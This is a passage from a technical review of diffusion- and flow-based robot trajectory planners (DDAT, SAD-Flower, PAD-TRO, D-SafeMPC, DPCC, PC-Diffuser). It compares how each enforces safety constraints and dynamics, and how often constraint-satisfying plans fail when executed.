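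The projections also made the plans more feasible. On Hopper, the statewise error fell from 0.11 with the plain state model to 0.0085 with the hull, and to 0.0004 when the model also predicted actions. The rollout's drift from the plan fell from 1.7 to 0.48 and 0.07, respectively.

The most convincing test used a real Unitree GO2. The robot had to walk three metres forward without falling or crossing the sidelines, following a ten-second plan with no replanning, though a controller at each joint still tracked the planned angle. DDAT succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, crossed a sideline in five and fell in two. The same kind of model without projections succeeded in 10, crossed a sideline in 16 and fell in four. Both had survived every trial in simulation. But the robot ran only three plans from each model, ten times each, so a single good or bad plan could account for a third of the result.

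DDAT's projection enforces the dynamics but does not keep trajectories out of obstacles. In the quadcopter experiment, the demonstrations avoid obstacles of radius 0.9, and the test reduces the radius to 0.7 to leave more room. The planner then generates several trajectories and keeps the one that satisfies the known state constraints for longest.

For the point robot, applying the two corrections in sequence violates one of the requirements, and the order determines which. If the first correction moves every waypoint out of the disc and DDAT's greedy projection, using the exact reachable set, then makes the moves feasible, the result is the path that the simple tracking controller took, with eight consecutive time steps inside the disc. If the obstacle correction comes last, the long jumps return. A single correction therefore has to enforce both requirements.

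### SAD-Flower: one program for three requirements

SAD-Flower, the method of Huang and colleagues, lets the learned flow run unchanged until a time T₀. After that it adds a correction u to the network's velocity v:

dτ/dt = v(τ, t) + u

The plan contains both states and actions. For each of them, a function h gives the signed distance to the edge of the allowed set, positive inside it. For the disc, h = ‖s‖ − 1. A single function measures how badly the whole plan violates the dynamics:

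V(τ) = ½ · Σₖ ‖s(k) − f(s(k−1), a(k−1))‖²

V is a Lyapunov function that is zero only if every transition in the plan obeys the dynamics. Like CoBL-Diffusion's squared distance to the goal, it has to keep decreasing.

The sampler chooses the smallest correction, measured by ‖u‖², that satisfies

- ∇h · (v + u) ≥ −φ(t) · h, for every state and every action
- ∇V · (v + u) ≤ −φ(t) · V

Both kinds of condition are linear in u, so this is a quadratic program.

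The last condition links neighbouring waypoints. The point robot's two middle waypoints are stuck at (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), with a planned move of 0.2 between them. The program can reduce V by lengthening this move, but only up to the action limit of 0.25. It can also bring the waypoints closer together. The barrier conditions forbid moving them straight towards each other through the disc, so they slide up along its edge. SafeDiffuser leaves them where they are because it has no term for the gap between them.

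### A gain that grows without limit

The gain is φ(t) = c/(1 − t)², and the main experiments use c = 0.5. Integrating the condition on V from T₀ gives

V(t) ≤ V(T₀) · exp(−c · [1/(1 − t) − 1/(1 − T₀)])

The exponent goes to minus infinity as t approaches 1, so V must vanish by the end of sampling, whatever its value at T₀. The same factor applies to any negative value of h. If the correction begins at t = 0.5, at most 1.8% of V remains at t = 0.9. With SafeFlow's slower gain, 1/(1 − t), up to 20% could remain.

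This growth lets the sampler start its corrections late, which avoids the harm that early corrections cause. In the maze, larger values of T₀ raised the score and increased the dynamics error only slightly.

### How well the plans met the requirements

Huang and colleagues compared their planner with several others on mazes with new obstacles and on locomotion under a low roof. The table gives the largest violation of the safety constraints and action limits in the plans, followed by the dynamics error V and the score.

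| Planner | Maze: safety | Actions | Dynamics | Score | Walker: safety | Actions | Dynamics | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.40 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Classifier guidance | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Flow matching | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.43 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
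| Decision Diffuser | 0.83 | 0.13 | 2.78 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| SAD-Flower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

SAD-Flower was the only planner to satisfy both the safety constraints and the action limits on every task where both applied. Its dynamics error was also low, but not zero. Because V is half a sum of squares, a value of 0.04 still means a combined residual of 0.28.

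In the maze, plain flow matching already had a dynamics error of only 0.02, but its plans went through the new obstacles. On the walker, its error was 0.44, and SAD-Flower reduced it about tenfold. In a simulated hand task with 39 state variables and 30 actions, SAD-Flower reduced the error only from 0.07 to 0.06, but it eliminated violations of the other two requirements.

The constraints can lower performance when they conflict with the task. On Hopper, SAD-Flower scored 0.93 with a roof at 1.6, 0.26 at 1.4 and 0.17 at 1.25. Decision Diffuser scored 1.11 with the roof at 1.4, but its plans passed through the roof. SAD-Flower's maze score is uncertain because one table reports 1.69 and a second reports 1.42 for the same task.

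When Huang and colleagues removed the condition on V, the planned actions could no longer reproduce the planned states, and the jumps between waypoints returned. Varying c from 0.4 to 1.0 caused no violations, and the maze score stayed between 1.50 and 1.65. Sampling a batch of ordinary plans and rejecting the unsafe ones did not work because the new constraints were absent from the model's training, so it was unlikely to produce plans that satisfied them.

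The program is also faster to solve than the full nonlinear problem. On Hopper, a sampling step took 0.06 seconds in one table and 0.14 in another, compared with 4.24 seconds for Römer and colleagues' planner, which scored 0.61.

### Does the program always have a solution?

The theorem guarantees a safe and feasible plan within the action limits if the program has a solution at every moment from T₀ onwards. Huang and colleagues prove that the barrier conditions can be satisfied together, and that the condition on V can be satisfied by itself, under mild assumptions about smoothness and the dynamics. They acknowledge that satisfying all these conditions at once can be impossible, but they believe this affects only isolated plans or small groups of plans that rarely arise. The program had a solution throughout their experiments.

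Failures can be more common than this suggests. If the cart needs one metre to stop but is only half a metre from a wall, no plan is both safe and feasible once the horizon is long enough to include the collision. If the program always had a solution, it would produce a safe and feasible plan, so it must fail at some point for every sample.

The program can also fail when a good plan exists. The point robot can reach its goal in fifteen moves by going above the disc, but the shortest route below is 3.83 units long, more than the 3.75 it can cover. Suppose the start and goal are fixed, as in the maze tests, and the sample is already close to a route below the disc when the correction begins. To switch sides, the waypoints would have to pass around the disc one after another, which would open a large gap between neighbours and increase the dynamics error. The condition on V does not allow this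 increase, so the sample stays below the disc, where every route is too long, and V cannot reach zero.

Activating the program late makes this more likely because the learned flow may already have moved the trajectory to one side before the program has any influence. A planner could draw another sample whenever the program fails, but the theorem does not cover how many samples that would take.

### Finite steps and learned dynamics

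The theorem describes continuous sampling, but a computer samples in finite steps. With 100 equal steps and c = 0.5, the gain multiplied by the step length is 50 in the last step. The linear barrier condition then allows h to fall by 50 times its current value, so a waypoint 0.001 outside the disc could end up 0.049 inside it. Enforcing the condition on V can similarly overshoot, turning a small residual into one 24 times as large in the opposite direction.

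Huang and colleagues found that the safety and action limits held for every number of steps they tried, so their implementation must handle the final steps more carefully than this simple scheme does. The plans showed some jitter with 25 steps, and the dynamics error was small enough to ignore with about 100.

A learned dynamics model introduces another error. If it is wrong by at most ζ per time step, and its predictions change by at most L times any change in the state, the true state after k steps lies within

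ξ = ζ · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

of the planned one. For the point robot L is 1, so the bound grows only in proportion to the number of moves. With L = 1.1 and 100 steps, a one-step error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 1,380, which is useless as a safety margin. The paper describes a stronger barrier condition that includes ξ and keeps the true states safe if the bound is correct. It turns the quadratic program into a slightly harder convex one. It does not restore exact feasibility, because V still measures agreement with the learned model.

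A rough dynamics model was often good enough. Huang and colleagues trained Hopper's model on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset. All plans stayed below the roof with 1% of the data, but with 0.1% there were violations averaging 0.07. The ordinary barrier conditions do not contain the dynamics model, so a poor model should not make planned states unsafe. Either the program sometimes failed in this test or the figures describe executed motion rather than planned states.

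### PAD-TRO: choosing among simulated next states

Chen and Paternain replace DDAT's convex program with random trials. Their planner simulates 250 random actions from the current state, replaces the planned next state with the closest result, and continues from there. Every state chosen this way comes from the simulator, so the method does not assume a convex reachable set. It is still greedy, and like DDAT it projects only some transitions at intermediate noise levels.

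The planner has no trained network. At each denoising step, it draws 256 trajectories, projects them and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. A quadrotor has four controls, so 250 random actions cover the possible actions about as densely as a grid with four values per control. For a quadruped with twelve motors, 250 actions would be equivalent to a grid with fewer than two values per motor.

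The test used a space of 6 by 6 by 3 metres containing 16 cylinders, with random starts and goals. The dynamics error is the average squared residual.

| Planner | Flights without collision | Distance from goal (m) | Dynamics error | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-Based Diffusion | 68% | 0.60 | 0 | 14.4 |
| DRAX | 21% | 0.15 | 3.31 | 8.3 |
| Conventional nonlinear solver | 53% | 0.07 | 0 | 12.6 |
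| PAD-TRO | 78% | 0 | 0 | 18.4 |

The two zeros for PAD-TRO are hard to reconcile. The method fixes the last state at the goal and projects only the earlier states, so nothing ensures that the final move is feasible. A random action is very unlikely to bring the quadrotor exactly to the goal.

The collisions are easier to explain. Obstacles enter only through a cost, which for each cylinder is

exp(−5 · (d² − r²))

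where d is the horizontal distance from its centre and r its radius. For a cylinder of radius 0.15 metres, this equals 1.12 at the centre, 1 at the surface and 0.82 at ten centimetres from the surface. Flying straight through the cylinder therefore costs only slightly more than touching it, and a shorter route can outweigh the difference.

### D-SafeMPC: solving for the whole trajectory

Model predictive control chooses a sequence of actions by solving an optimisation problem that includes the dynamics and constraints. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) uses it to correct samples during denoising. Unlike DDAT, D-SafeMPC considers all the time steps in the horizon together.

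The sampler takes 20 denoising steps. After the noisiest ones, it guides the actions with gradients from a barrier function and a Lyapunov function, as CoBL-Diffusion does. In the last ten steps, an optimiser then searches for the trajectory τ that stays closest to the guided sample τ̃ while obeying the dynamics and avoiding the obstacles. Its objective is

½ τᵀQτ − τ̃ᵀQτ

which equals ½ (τ − τ̃)ᵀQ(τ − τ̃) apart from a constant. The correction is therefore a projection, with the matrix Q setting how much each entry counts. The corrected trajectory becomes the input to the next denoising step.

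Guidance matters because the optimiser has limited time and can fail if it starts from a poor trajectory. On a simulated robot arm, D-SafeMPC reached the goal and satisfied every safety constraint in 80% of runs with static obstacles, and in 100%, 87.5% and 92.5% of runs in three settings with moving ones. In the same four settings, the best variant of Römer and colleagues' planner, which corrects samples without this guidance, succeeded in 90%, 80%, 60% and 75% of runs. CoBL-Diffusion, which uses guidance without the optimiser, succeeded in only 5%, 10%, 77.5% and 80%. Each average comes from ten random seeds, so the static setting is only weak evidence that Römer and colleagues' planner does better there than D-SafeMPC. D-SafeMPC was also given the future positions of all the moving obstacles.

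Sayar and colleagues then ran the planner on a real Franka arm among static cylinders. They scaled the arm's dynamic limits down to 5% to minimise controller errors. The test shows that the method can run on hardware, but it is weak evidence about fast motion, where the model and the real arm would differ more. The description of the experiment gives no success rate. The optimisation problem as printed omits action limits, although the paper's theory assumes bounded actions.

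### Equations, simulators and data

The methods differ in what they need to know about the robot.

| Method | Dynamics model | Demonstrations | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDAT | Simulator | Yes | No constraint during sampling |
| SAD-Flower | Differentiable model, known or learned | Yes | Hard constraint |
| PAD-TRO | Simulator | No | Soft cost |
| D-SafeMPC | Equations that an optimiser can use | Yes | Hard constraint |

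DDAT and PAD-TRO don't need gradients from the simulator, but they call it many times. Once PAD-TRO projects every transition, 256 trajectories of 50 time steps need about three million simulated moves per denoising step. DDAT's hull needs 2,400 simulated moves for one Hopper plan of 300 time steps, and would need about two million for a quadruped plan of 500. The version of DDAT with a corrected action avoids this growth. On an ordinary processor, generating eight Hopper plans took 28 seconds with the plain hull and one second with the corrected action.

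SAD-Flower uses the gradient of V, which requires the derivatives of f with respect to states and actions. For the maze robot, these come from a simple linear formula. For other robots, a neural network can learn f from the demonstrations, and differentiating the network gives the derivatives. This requires neither equations of motion nor a simulator, but the demonstrations must cover the corrected motion as well as the original one. If Hopper's demonstrations contain only high jumps, they include few examples of how it moves under a low roof, so the learned dynamics are least reliable in the states towards which the safety constraint pushes the plan.

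## How often do plans that satisfy the constraints fail when they are executed?

The failure rate ranges from almost zero to most runs, depending mainly on how well the planner's dynamics model matches the robot and on whether the plan keeps a margin from the constraints. In simulations by Römer and colleagues, a planner that projected its plans onto the safe and feasible set still violated a constraint in about half of its episodes. A small safety margin reduced this to 2%. Several other studies check the constraints only on the plan, so their figures do not include failures during execution.

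### How a safe plan turns into an unsafe rollout

Model mismatch is the simplest cause. If the robot ends a move at s + Δs instead of s, then

b(s + Δs) ≈ b(s) + ∇b(s) · Δs

so only the part of the error that points towards the obstacle does harm. At the edge of the disc, ∇b has length 2, and an error of 0.01 towards the centre lowers b from 0 to −0.02. Projected plans often run along the edge, where nothing absorbs the error.

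In Constrained Diffusers, Zhang and colleagues use the same expansion to estimate the effect of a wrong action. They also added errors to the network that infers Hopper's actions. With errors of 2%, 10% and 25%, the projected version's violation rate was 1.76%, 1.98% and 2.09%, compared with 0.29% in the main experiment. They consider a 10% error acceptable, but at that level the primal-dual version's reward fell from 3,551 to 2,690.

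Tracking error arises when a lower-level controller follows the plan with a delay. Suppose the point robot's plan is the shortest detour over a circle of radius 1.01, and the controller closes only half the distance to the scheduled waypoint at each time step. The robot then cuts the corner and spends six consecutive time steps inside the disc, up to 0.04 deep, although every waypoint is safe and every planned move is within the limit. For this reason, *PC-Diffuser* simulates a tracking controller's response to the waypoints and applies its safety conditions to the simulated motion.

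The robot can also violate a constraint between two safe waypoints. A straight move of 0.25 between two points on the disc's edge passes up to 0.008 inside the disc, so the margin must be about 0.018 to cover both this and a model mismatch of 0.01. Thin obstacles are a bigger problem because a wall 0.1 thick can fit entirely between two safe waypoints.

A plan goes out of date when obstacles move differently than the planner predicted. In Zhang and colleagues' ball task, the planner assumes that the obstacle ball moves at a constant velocity, so the later part of the plan becomes invalid as soon as the ball turns. For the same reason, CoBL-Diffusion collided more often among pedestrians when it had to predict their paths.

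Finally, replanning can lead the robot into a state from which no safe continuation exists. Suppose the cart on a rail is travelling at 4 metres per second towards a wall 3 metres ahead and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 4 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. A planner that looks 0.7 seconds ahead can still find a plan that is safe and feasible throughout, since the cart covers only 2.8 metres in that time even without braking. The planner will not fail to find a safe plan until a few time steps later.

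The starting distance matters for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues placed the obstacle ball close to the robot and measured how often the robot violated the constraint. The projected version's violation rate was 74.6% when the two started in contact, 57.8% with a gap equal to 10% of their combined radii, and 19.6% with a gap of 25%. The augmented Lagrangian version's rate fell from 70.1% to 8.0% over the same range.

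### Projection with a dynamics model

Römer and colleagues' planner, Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints (DPCC), addresses model mismatch directly. At each time step it works as follows:

1. Observe the current state and draw four arrays of noise, each covering eight time steps.
2. Apply an ordinary denoising step to each array, including the fresh noise.
3. Replace each result τ with the plan y that minimises ‖y − τ‖², subject to safe states, allowed actions and y's own dynamics, s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)).
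4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all 20 denoising steps are complete.
5. Select one of the four plans, execute its first action and start again.

If the projection includes the dynamics, every planned position depends on the actions before it. A solver that moves a waypoint out of an obstacle must then also change the actions that lead to that waypoint.

The selection in step 5 matters because the plans may take different routes. If the point robot faces the middle of the disc and picks a plan at random each time, it may start upwards, then downwards, and make little progress. DPCC-R picks at random. DPCC-T picks the plan closest to the one it chose at the previous time step, which discourages switching. DPCC-C adds up how far the projections moved each plan during denoising,

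cost(j) = Σᵢ ‖τ̃ᵢ(j) − Π(τ̃ᵢ(j))‖²

where τ̃ᵢ(j) is plan j just before the projection at denoising step i, and picks the plan with the lowest total. The chosen plan is the one that needed the least correction, so it should retain most of what the network learned.

A vehicle's initial choice of plan can affect the states it reaches later and the plans it makes there. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a study of driving planners, tests for this effect. It also treats the quality of the candidate plans and the choice among them as separate questions.

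### The tightening theorem

Assume again that the true next state is f(s, a) + w, with ‖w‖ ≤ γ. The planner replaces the safe set S with a smaller one:

S̃ = {s : s + w ∈ S for every w with ‖w‖ ≤ γ}

For the point robot, this means enlarging the disc's radius from 1 to 1 + γ. By the theorem, every state the robot reaches is in S if the robot starts in S, replans after each action, and uses only plans that satisfy the dynamics model and the tightened constraints.

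The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the current state s(k) is safe. According to the model, the plan's first action a(k) leads to f(s(k), a(k)), which lies in S̃. The true next state is within γ of that point. By the definition of S̃, every state within γ of that point is in S, so the true next state is safe. The same argument applies at each later step.

The proof uses only the first move of each plan. A fixed margin is therefore enough for an episode of any length, because errors do not accumulate when the robot measures its true state before each new plan. With γ = 0.01, the point robot needs a margin of 0.01 if it replans after every move, but 0.05 if it executes five moves first. The remaining waypoints still help the planner avoid states from which the next problem has no solution.

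The margin also removes routes. Any gap narrower than 2γ closes. For the point robot, a margin of more than about 0.13 makes the detour too long to complete in fifteen moves.

### The obstacle task

Römer and colleagues tested DPCC on a simulated robot arm that must reach a line without hitting any of six obstacles. The state contains the current and desired positions of the arm's tip in the plane, and the action is a desired velocity for a lower-level controller. The 96 demonstrations cover 24 routes around the obstacles, four for each route.

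At test time, the researchers added areas that the tip must not enter, bounded by circles and straight lines. Only 10, 4 and 7 of the 96 demonstrations satisfied the three sets of new constraints, respectively. After the researchers tightened the constraints, only 1, 0 and 2 did. The dynamics model adds velocity times the time step to both positions. It leaves out the lower-level controller, so the controller's behaviour counts as model mismatch. The researchers estimated γ at 0.025 from 100 runs without the new constraints.

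They used five training seeds and ten test seeds for each constraint set, which gives 150 episodes over the three sets. The table shows averages. Every projection except the one marked "without dynamics" includes the dynamics model, and DPCC uses the DPCC-C selection rule.

| Method | Margin | Reached goal | Reached goal without violation | Time steps in violation | Time steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
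| Diffuser | no | 100% | 7% | 17.8 | 76.7 |
| Guidance | no | 99% | 9% | 17.3 | 74.5 |
| Guidance | yes | 96% | 13% | 17.4 | 75.6 |
| Projection without dynamics | no | 99% | 7% | 17.8 | 76.7 |
| Projection without dynamics | yes | 99% | 7% | 18.0 | 76.1 |
| Projection after sampling | no | 95% | 32% | 8.2 | 84.5 |
| Projection after sampling | yes | 100% | 96% | 0.1 | 79.1 |
| DPCC | no | 96% | 49% | 6.0 | 76.1 |
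| DPCC | yes | 100% | 98% | 0.0 | 69.0 |

The table does not include the share of episodes with a violation when DPCC ran without the margin, but the other figures put it between 47% and 51%. DPCC reached the goal in 96% of episodes and did so safely in 49%, so it reached the goal with a violation in 47%. The remaining 4% did not reach the goal and may also have included violations.

The violations were rarely brief. Episodes averaged 6.0 violating time steps overall, or about twelve among those with any violation. When a plan runs along a boundary, even a small error can push the robot across it at many points.

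Most of the improvement comes from combining the margin with a dynamics model. The margin alone only raised guidance from 9% to 13% and left projection without dynamics at 7%. The dynamics model alone reached 32% with one projection and 49% with repeated projection. With both, even a single projection after sampling reached 96%.

Repeated projection adds little to safety once the margin is in place, since the difference between 96% and 98% is only about three episodes out of 150. It improves speed more clearly. DPCC reached the goal in 69 time steps, compared with 79 for the single projection. With the margin, all three selection rules had success rates close to 100%, but random selection took longer to reach the goal.

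Projection without dynamics performed almost exactly like Diffuser. Römer and colleagues explain that repeated projections destroy the plan's feasibility and the network cannot restore it. The close match suggests more specifically that the projection corrected the planned positions but the robot kept executing nearly the same actions.

### A wrong time step

Römer and colleagues also gave DPCC a deliberately wrong dynamics model by changing the time step that it assumes.

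| Assumed time step relative to the true one | Reached goal | Reached goal without violation | Time steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 86% | 85.7 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99% | 73.1 |
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 69.0 |
| 2 | 99% | 95% | 76.6 |
| 4 | 88% | 77% | 152.0 |

Assuming a time step that was wrong by a factor of two made little difference. When the assumed time step was a quarter of the true one, the robot moved four times as far as the model predicted and violated a constraint in 14% of episodes. When the assumed time step was four times the true one, the robot fell short of its predicted positions, took more than twice as long to reach the goal, and violated a constraint in 11% to 23% of episodes.

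The team concludes that a very inaccurate model works much better than none, and the result of 77% against 7% supports this. But a wrong time step is a mild error, because it changes the length of each predicted move, not its direction. A robot that drifts sideways or slips on a wet floor would be a harder test.

### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

If the theorem's assumptions hold, no violations can occur. But 2% of the episodes with the margin had one, so at least one assumption must have failed in those episodes.

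Plans could fail because the error exceeds its assumed bound, γ. The proof requires a γ that no error ever exceeds, but 0.025 is an estimate from 100 runs. If those runs lasted 77 time steps each, like Diffuser's episodes, they provided about 7,700 observed errors. Even if none of these exceeded 0.025 and all were independent, up to 0.04% of future errors could exceed it, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an error above 0.025 would occur in up to 2.7% of 69-step episodes. The true figure could be higher because the runs did not include the new constraints. Steering around additional obstacles may require sharper turns, which a lower-level controller usually follows less accurately.

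The proof also assumes that the projection has a solution at every time step, but the method does not ensure this. For the point robot beside one disc, a safe next move always exists. If an error leaves the robot 1.00 from the centre, it can return to 1.01 by moving 0.01, far below its limit. No safe move exists for a cart that is going too fast to stop, or for a robot in a passage that is too narrow once the margin is added.

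As printed, the tightened constraints also apply to the plan's first state, the robot's current state, which the planner cannot change. If an error has pushed that state into the margin, it is safe but violates the tightened constraints, so the problem has no solution. The proof requires the tightened constraints only for later states, so they can be dropped for the first.

The solver can also stop without a valid plan when the feasible set is not convex. Huang and colleagues found evidence of this when they ran DPCC on Hopper. They set the roof at 1.5 during planning and measured violations against the true limit of 1.6. The plans still exceeded 1.6 by 0.01 to 0.02 on average for the three selection rules, so some must have broken the tightened limit by more than 0.1. These violations were already in the plans, before any model mismatch could play a role. Huang and colleagues attribute them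 to optimising early, noisy samples that may be difficult or impossible to correct.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the states at the time steps, not the motion between them. It also does not ensure that the robot will reach its goal.

### The margin in another group's tests

Sayar and colleagues ran DPCC with all three selection rules to compare it with D-SafeMPC. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal and satisfied every constraint, first without the margin and then with it.

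| Selection rule | Static obstacles | Moving, setting 1 | Moving, setting 2 | Moving, setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least corrected (DPCC-C) | 90%, 70% | 75%, 70% | 45%, 57.5% | 42.5%, 65% |
| Closest to previous plan (DPCC-T) | 80%, 85% | 35%, 45% | 5%, 12.5% | 27.5%, 35% |
| Random (DPCC-R) | 35%, 70% | 45%, 80% | 27.5%, 60% | 67.5%, 75% |

The margin helped in ten of the twelve comparisons, but success stayed far below the 98% reported in the original paper. With static obstacles, DPCC-C succeeded in 14 of 20 runs with the margin, down from 18 without it. Chance could easily explain this drop, but the margin could also have closed off useful routes.

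A run in this table counts as a failure if it doesn't reach the goal, even if it violates no constraint. In ten of the twelve cases with the margin, every run that reached the goal without a collision also satisfied all the other constraints. The failed runs in those cases either collided or never reached the goal, and the published rates combine the two.

The choice of plan mattered much more with moving obstacles than in the original task. DPCC-T did worst in every moving-obstacle setting, with and without the margin. It favors staying close to the previous plan, which is probably a poor rule when an obstacle has since moved into that plan's path.

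### Where the studies check their constraints

The table compares six of the main studies. In closed-loop execution the robot replans as it goes, and in open-loop execution it follows one plan to the end.

| Study | Constraints checked on | Execution | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues (SafeDiffuser) | Probably the plan | Closed loop, for the score | Simulation |
| Huang and colleagues (SAD-Flower) | Plan | No violations reported from execution | Simulation |
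| Zhang and colleagues (Constrained Diffusers) | Plan in the maze, rollout with the moving ball, both on Hopper and the swimmer | Closed loop, one action per plan | Simulation |
| Römer and colleagues (DPCC) | Rollout | Closed loop, one action per plan | Simulation |
| Sayar and colleagues (D-SafeMPC) | Rollout | Closed loop, one action per plan | Simulation, plus a real arm without success rates |
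| Bouvier and colleagues (DDAT) | Rollout | Open loop | Simulation, plus 30 hardware trials per model |

None of these studies gives a hardware failure rate for plans that the sampler had corrected to avoid obstacles. Bouvier and colleagues' trials come closest, but their projection enforced the dynamics, not the sidelines the robot had to stay within.

A plan can also violate a constraint in states that the robot never visits. *P3* (2026) sums the violations over a whole plan, including its predicted observations, or takes their maximum, although the robot executes only the first action before it replans. This score is useful for choosing among plans, but it does not estimate how often the robot will break a constraint.

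Rollout rates are also hard to compare because some studies count time steps and others count episodes. Without the margin, DPCC's robot violated the constraints in about 8% of its time steps but in 47% to 51% of its episodes. Zhang and colleagues' much lower rate of 0.29% for Hopper could still mean a violation in every 1,000-step episode if it counts time steps, since it would amount to about three steps in every 1,000.

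A low violation rate can also mean that the robot has stopped doing its task. Zhang and colleagues let the swimmer execute one, two or three actions before replanning. When Diffuser went from one action per plan to two, its violation rate fell from 1.30% to 0.20%, but its reward fell from 57.4 to 12.4. With three actions, the reward was 0.7. A swimmer that barely moves rarely exceeds a limit on joint speed. The corrected planners also lost most of their reward, which the team attributes to errors that accumulate between plans.

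### Plans and rollouts on the same task

Of the six studies in the table, only Zhang and colleagues' reports constraint violations for both plans and rollouts on the same task. On the swimmer, the projected version's plans were fully safe and the primal-dual version's were slightly unsafe, but total violations during execution were 0.61 for the projected version and 0.02 for the primal-dual version.

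For uncorrected plans, the gap between planned and executed violations depended on the robot. For Diffuser, the two were nearly equal on Hopper, at 2.55 and 2.61, but on the swimmer they were 8.38 and 1.12. Checking a plan can therefore overestimate or underestimate the violations that occur when it is executed.

*Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) also reports fewer violations and higher success rates for its method than for planners that use projection, even though its method does not guarantee that each sample satisfies the constraints. The paper attributes this to projection producing less realistic trajectories, which harm later behaviour even though they satisfy the constraints within each planning horizon.

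The largest gap between planning and execution was in Giaretta and colleagues' broad maze, where 78% of Projected Diffusion's runs were unsafe although every plan had passed the check for added obstacles, which did not cover the maze's original walls. DPCC's 47% to 51% is a better measure of the failures that execution alone can cause, because its projection included both the new constraints and a dynamics model.

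## Can safety be certified on the executed motion instead of on the plan?

Safety can be certified on the executed motion, but the certificate is only as reliable as the assumptions about the robot, its sensors and everything moving around it. One approach simulates how the robot would follow the plan and corrects the simulated motion during sampling. Another leaves the sampler unchanged and verifies each segment of motion just before the robot executes it, keeping a safe way to stop available.

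### PC-Diffuser: correcting a simulated drive

*PC-Diffuser*, by Eugene Ku and Yiwei Lyu, adds a safety correction to DiffusionPlanner, a driving planner that also predicts the paths of nearby vehicles. Each denoising step proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the clean estimate, which is a sequence of waypoints.
2. List every vehicle that comes too close to the car in this estimate. A listed vehicle stays on the list for all later denoising steps.
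3. At the current planning step, let a tracking controller choose the steering and acceleration that follow the waypoints. The car obeys a bicycle model, which represents it with one front and one rear wheel.
4. Keep the steering, but change the speed by the smallest amount that satisfies a barrier condition for every listed vehicle.
5. Simulate the next state, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the end of the horizon.
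6. Replace the clean estimate with the simulated drive, add noise and continue denoising.

The barrier function is h = d − d_safe, where d is the shortest distance between the two vehicles' centre lines, which run from the middle of the front to the middle of the rear. All points within a fixed distance of a centre line form a capsule, which fits a car better than a circle does. A circle around a car 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide needs a radius of about 2.6 metres, so two cars side by side in lanes 3.5 metres apart would count as colliding.

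With the steering fixed, the rate at which h changes is proportional to the speed v, and the condition becomes

c · v + α(h) ≥ 0

where c is negative if driving forward reduces the clearance. This condition acts along planning time, on a motion that the modelled car can perform, whereas SafeDiffuser's acts along diffusion time. Ku and Lyu leave the steering alone because a change of path could take the car into the next lane and away from the behaviour that the network learned.

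### Gaps in the proof

The theorem is that at least one speed satisfies the condition whenever h ≥ 0. If driving forward does not reduce the clearance, any speed satisfies it. Otherwise the car can choose v = 0, which makes the first term zero.

A real car cannot drop to v = 0 instantly. Ku and Lyu first write the problem with a set of allowed accelerations, but the program they solve for the speed does not limit acceleration. Suppose α(h) = h, in metres and seconds, and a stationary vehicle comes into view 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. The condition allows a speed of at most 5 metres per second. To slow to that speed within a time step of 0.1 seconds, the car would have to brake at 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity.

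The derivative of h as printed also appears to omit the other vehicle's motion. The program uses that vehicle's predicted position at every planning step, but not its velocity. If an oncoming car is 5 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second, h falls at 10 metres per second even when the planner's car is standing still. The true condition allows h to fall at only 5 metres per second, so no forward speed satisfies it. Behind a moving car, the omission makes the planner too cautious. Two cars driving at 10 metres per second with 5 metres of clearance keep that clearance, but the formula limits the follower to 5 metres per second, as if the leading car were parked.

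The proof also requires the two centre lines to have a unique pair of closest points. Ku and Lyu note that the pair is unique if the lines are not parallel, which they consider the usual case, but cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are often parallel.

Finally, the implementation uses slack variables, which allow violations of the barrier condition but penalize them. The program printed in the paper has none, and under the theorem it would never need them. But Ku and Lyu report how often the slack was active. This frequency fell steadily as denoising progressed, and it was higher when the planner corrected only the final estimate. Whenever the slack is active, the corrected motion lacks the theorem's certificate.

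### Results where the base planner crashed

Ku and Lyu tested the planner in the nuPlan benchmark, where simulated traffic reacts to the car. They used all 68 scenarios in which DiffusionPlanner collided on Val14, a standard test set. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress, legality and comfort. Each of the last three rows shows PC-Diffuser with one component removed.

| Planner | Collisions | Score |
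|---|---|---|
| DiffusionPlanner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Classifier guidance | 74.29% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 81.43% | 0.10 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 78.57% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 88.57% | 0.07 |
| Predictive control with barriers | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |
| Correction only at the end | 16.91% | 0.47 |
| All nearby vehicles constrained | 11.76% | 0.47 |
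| No tracking controller | 21.32% | 0.30 |

The tracking controller made the largest difference of the three components. Without it, the planner only re-timed the motion along the path, but still did much better than every competing method. This suggests that much of the gain comes from changing the speed while keeping the path. None of the ablations tests this directly, because none lets the same filter change the steering. Predictive control with barriers can steer as well as brake, and in one example it swerved into the oncoming lane.

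Correcting every estimate instead of only the last one prevented four or five collisions, a small number to draw conclusions from. Planning also took five times as long as with the base planner, compared with 1.5 times as long for a single correction. At the resulting two plans per second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres between plans.

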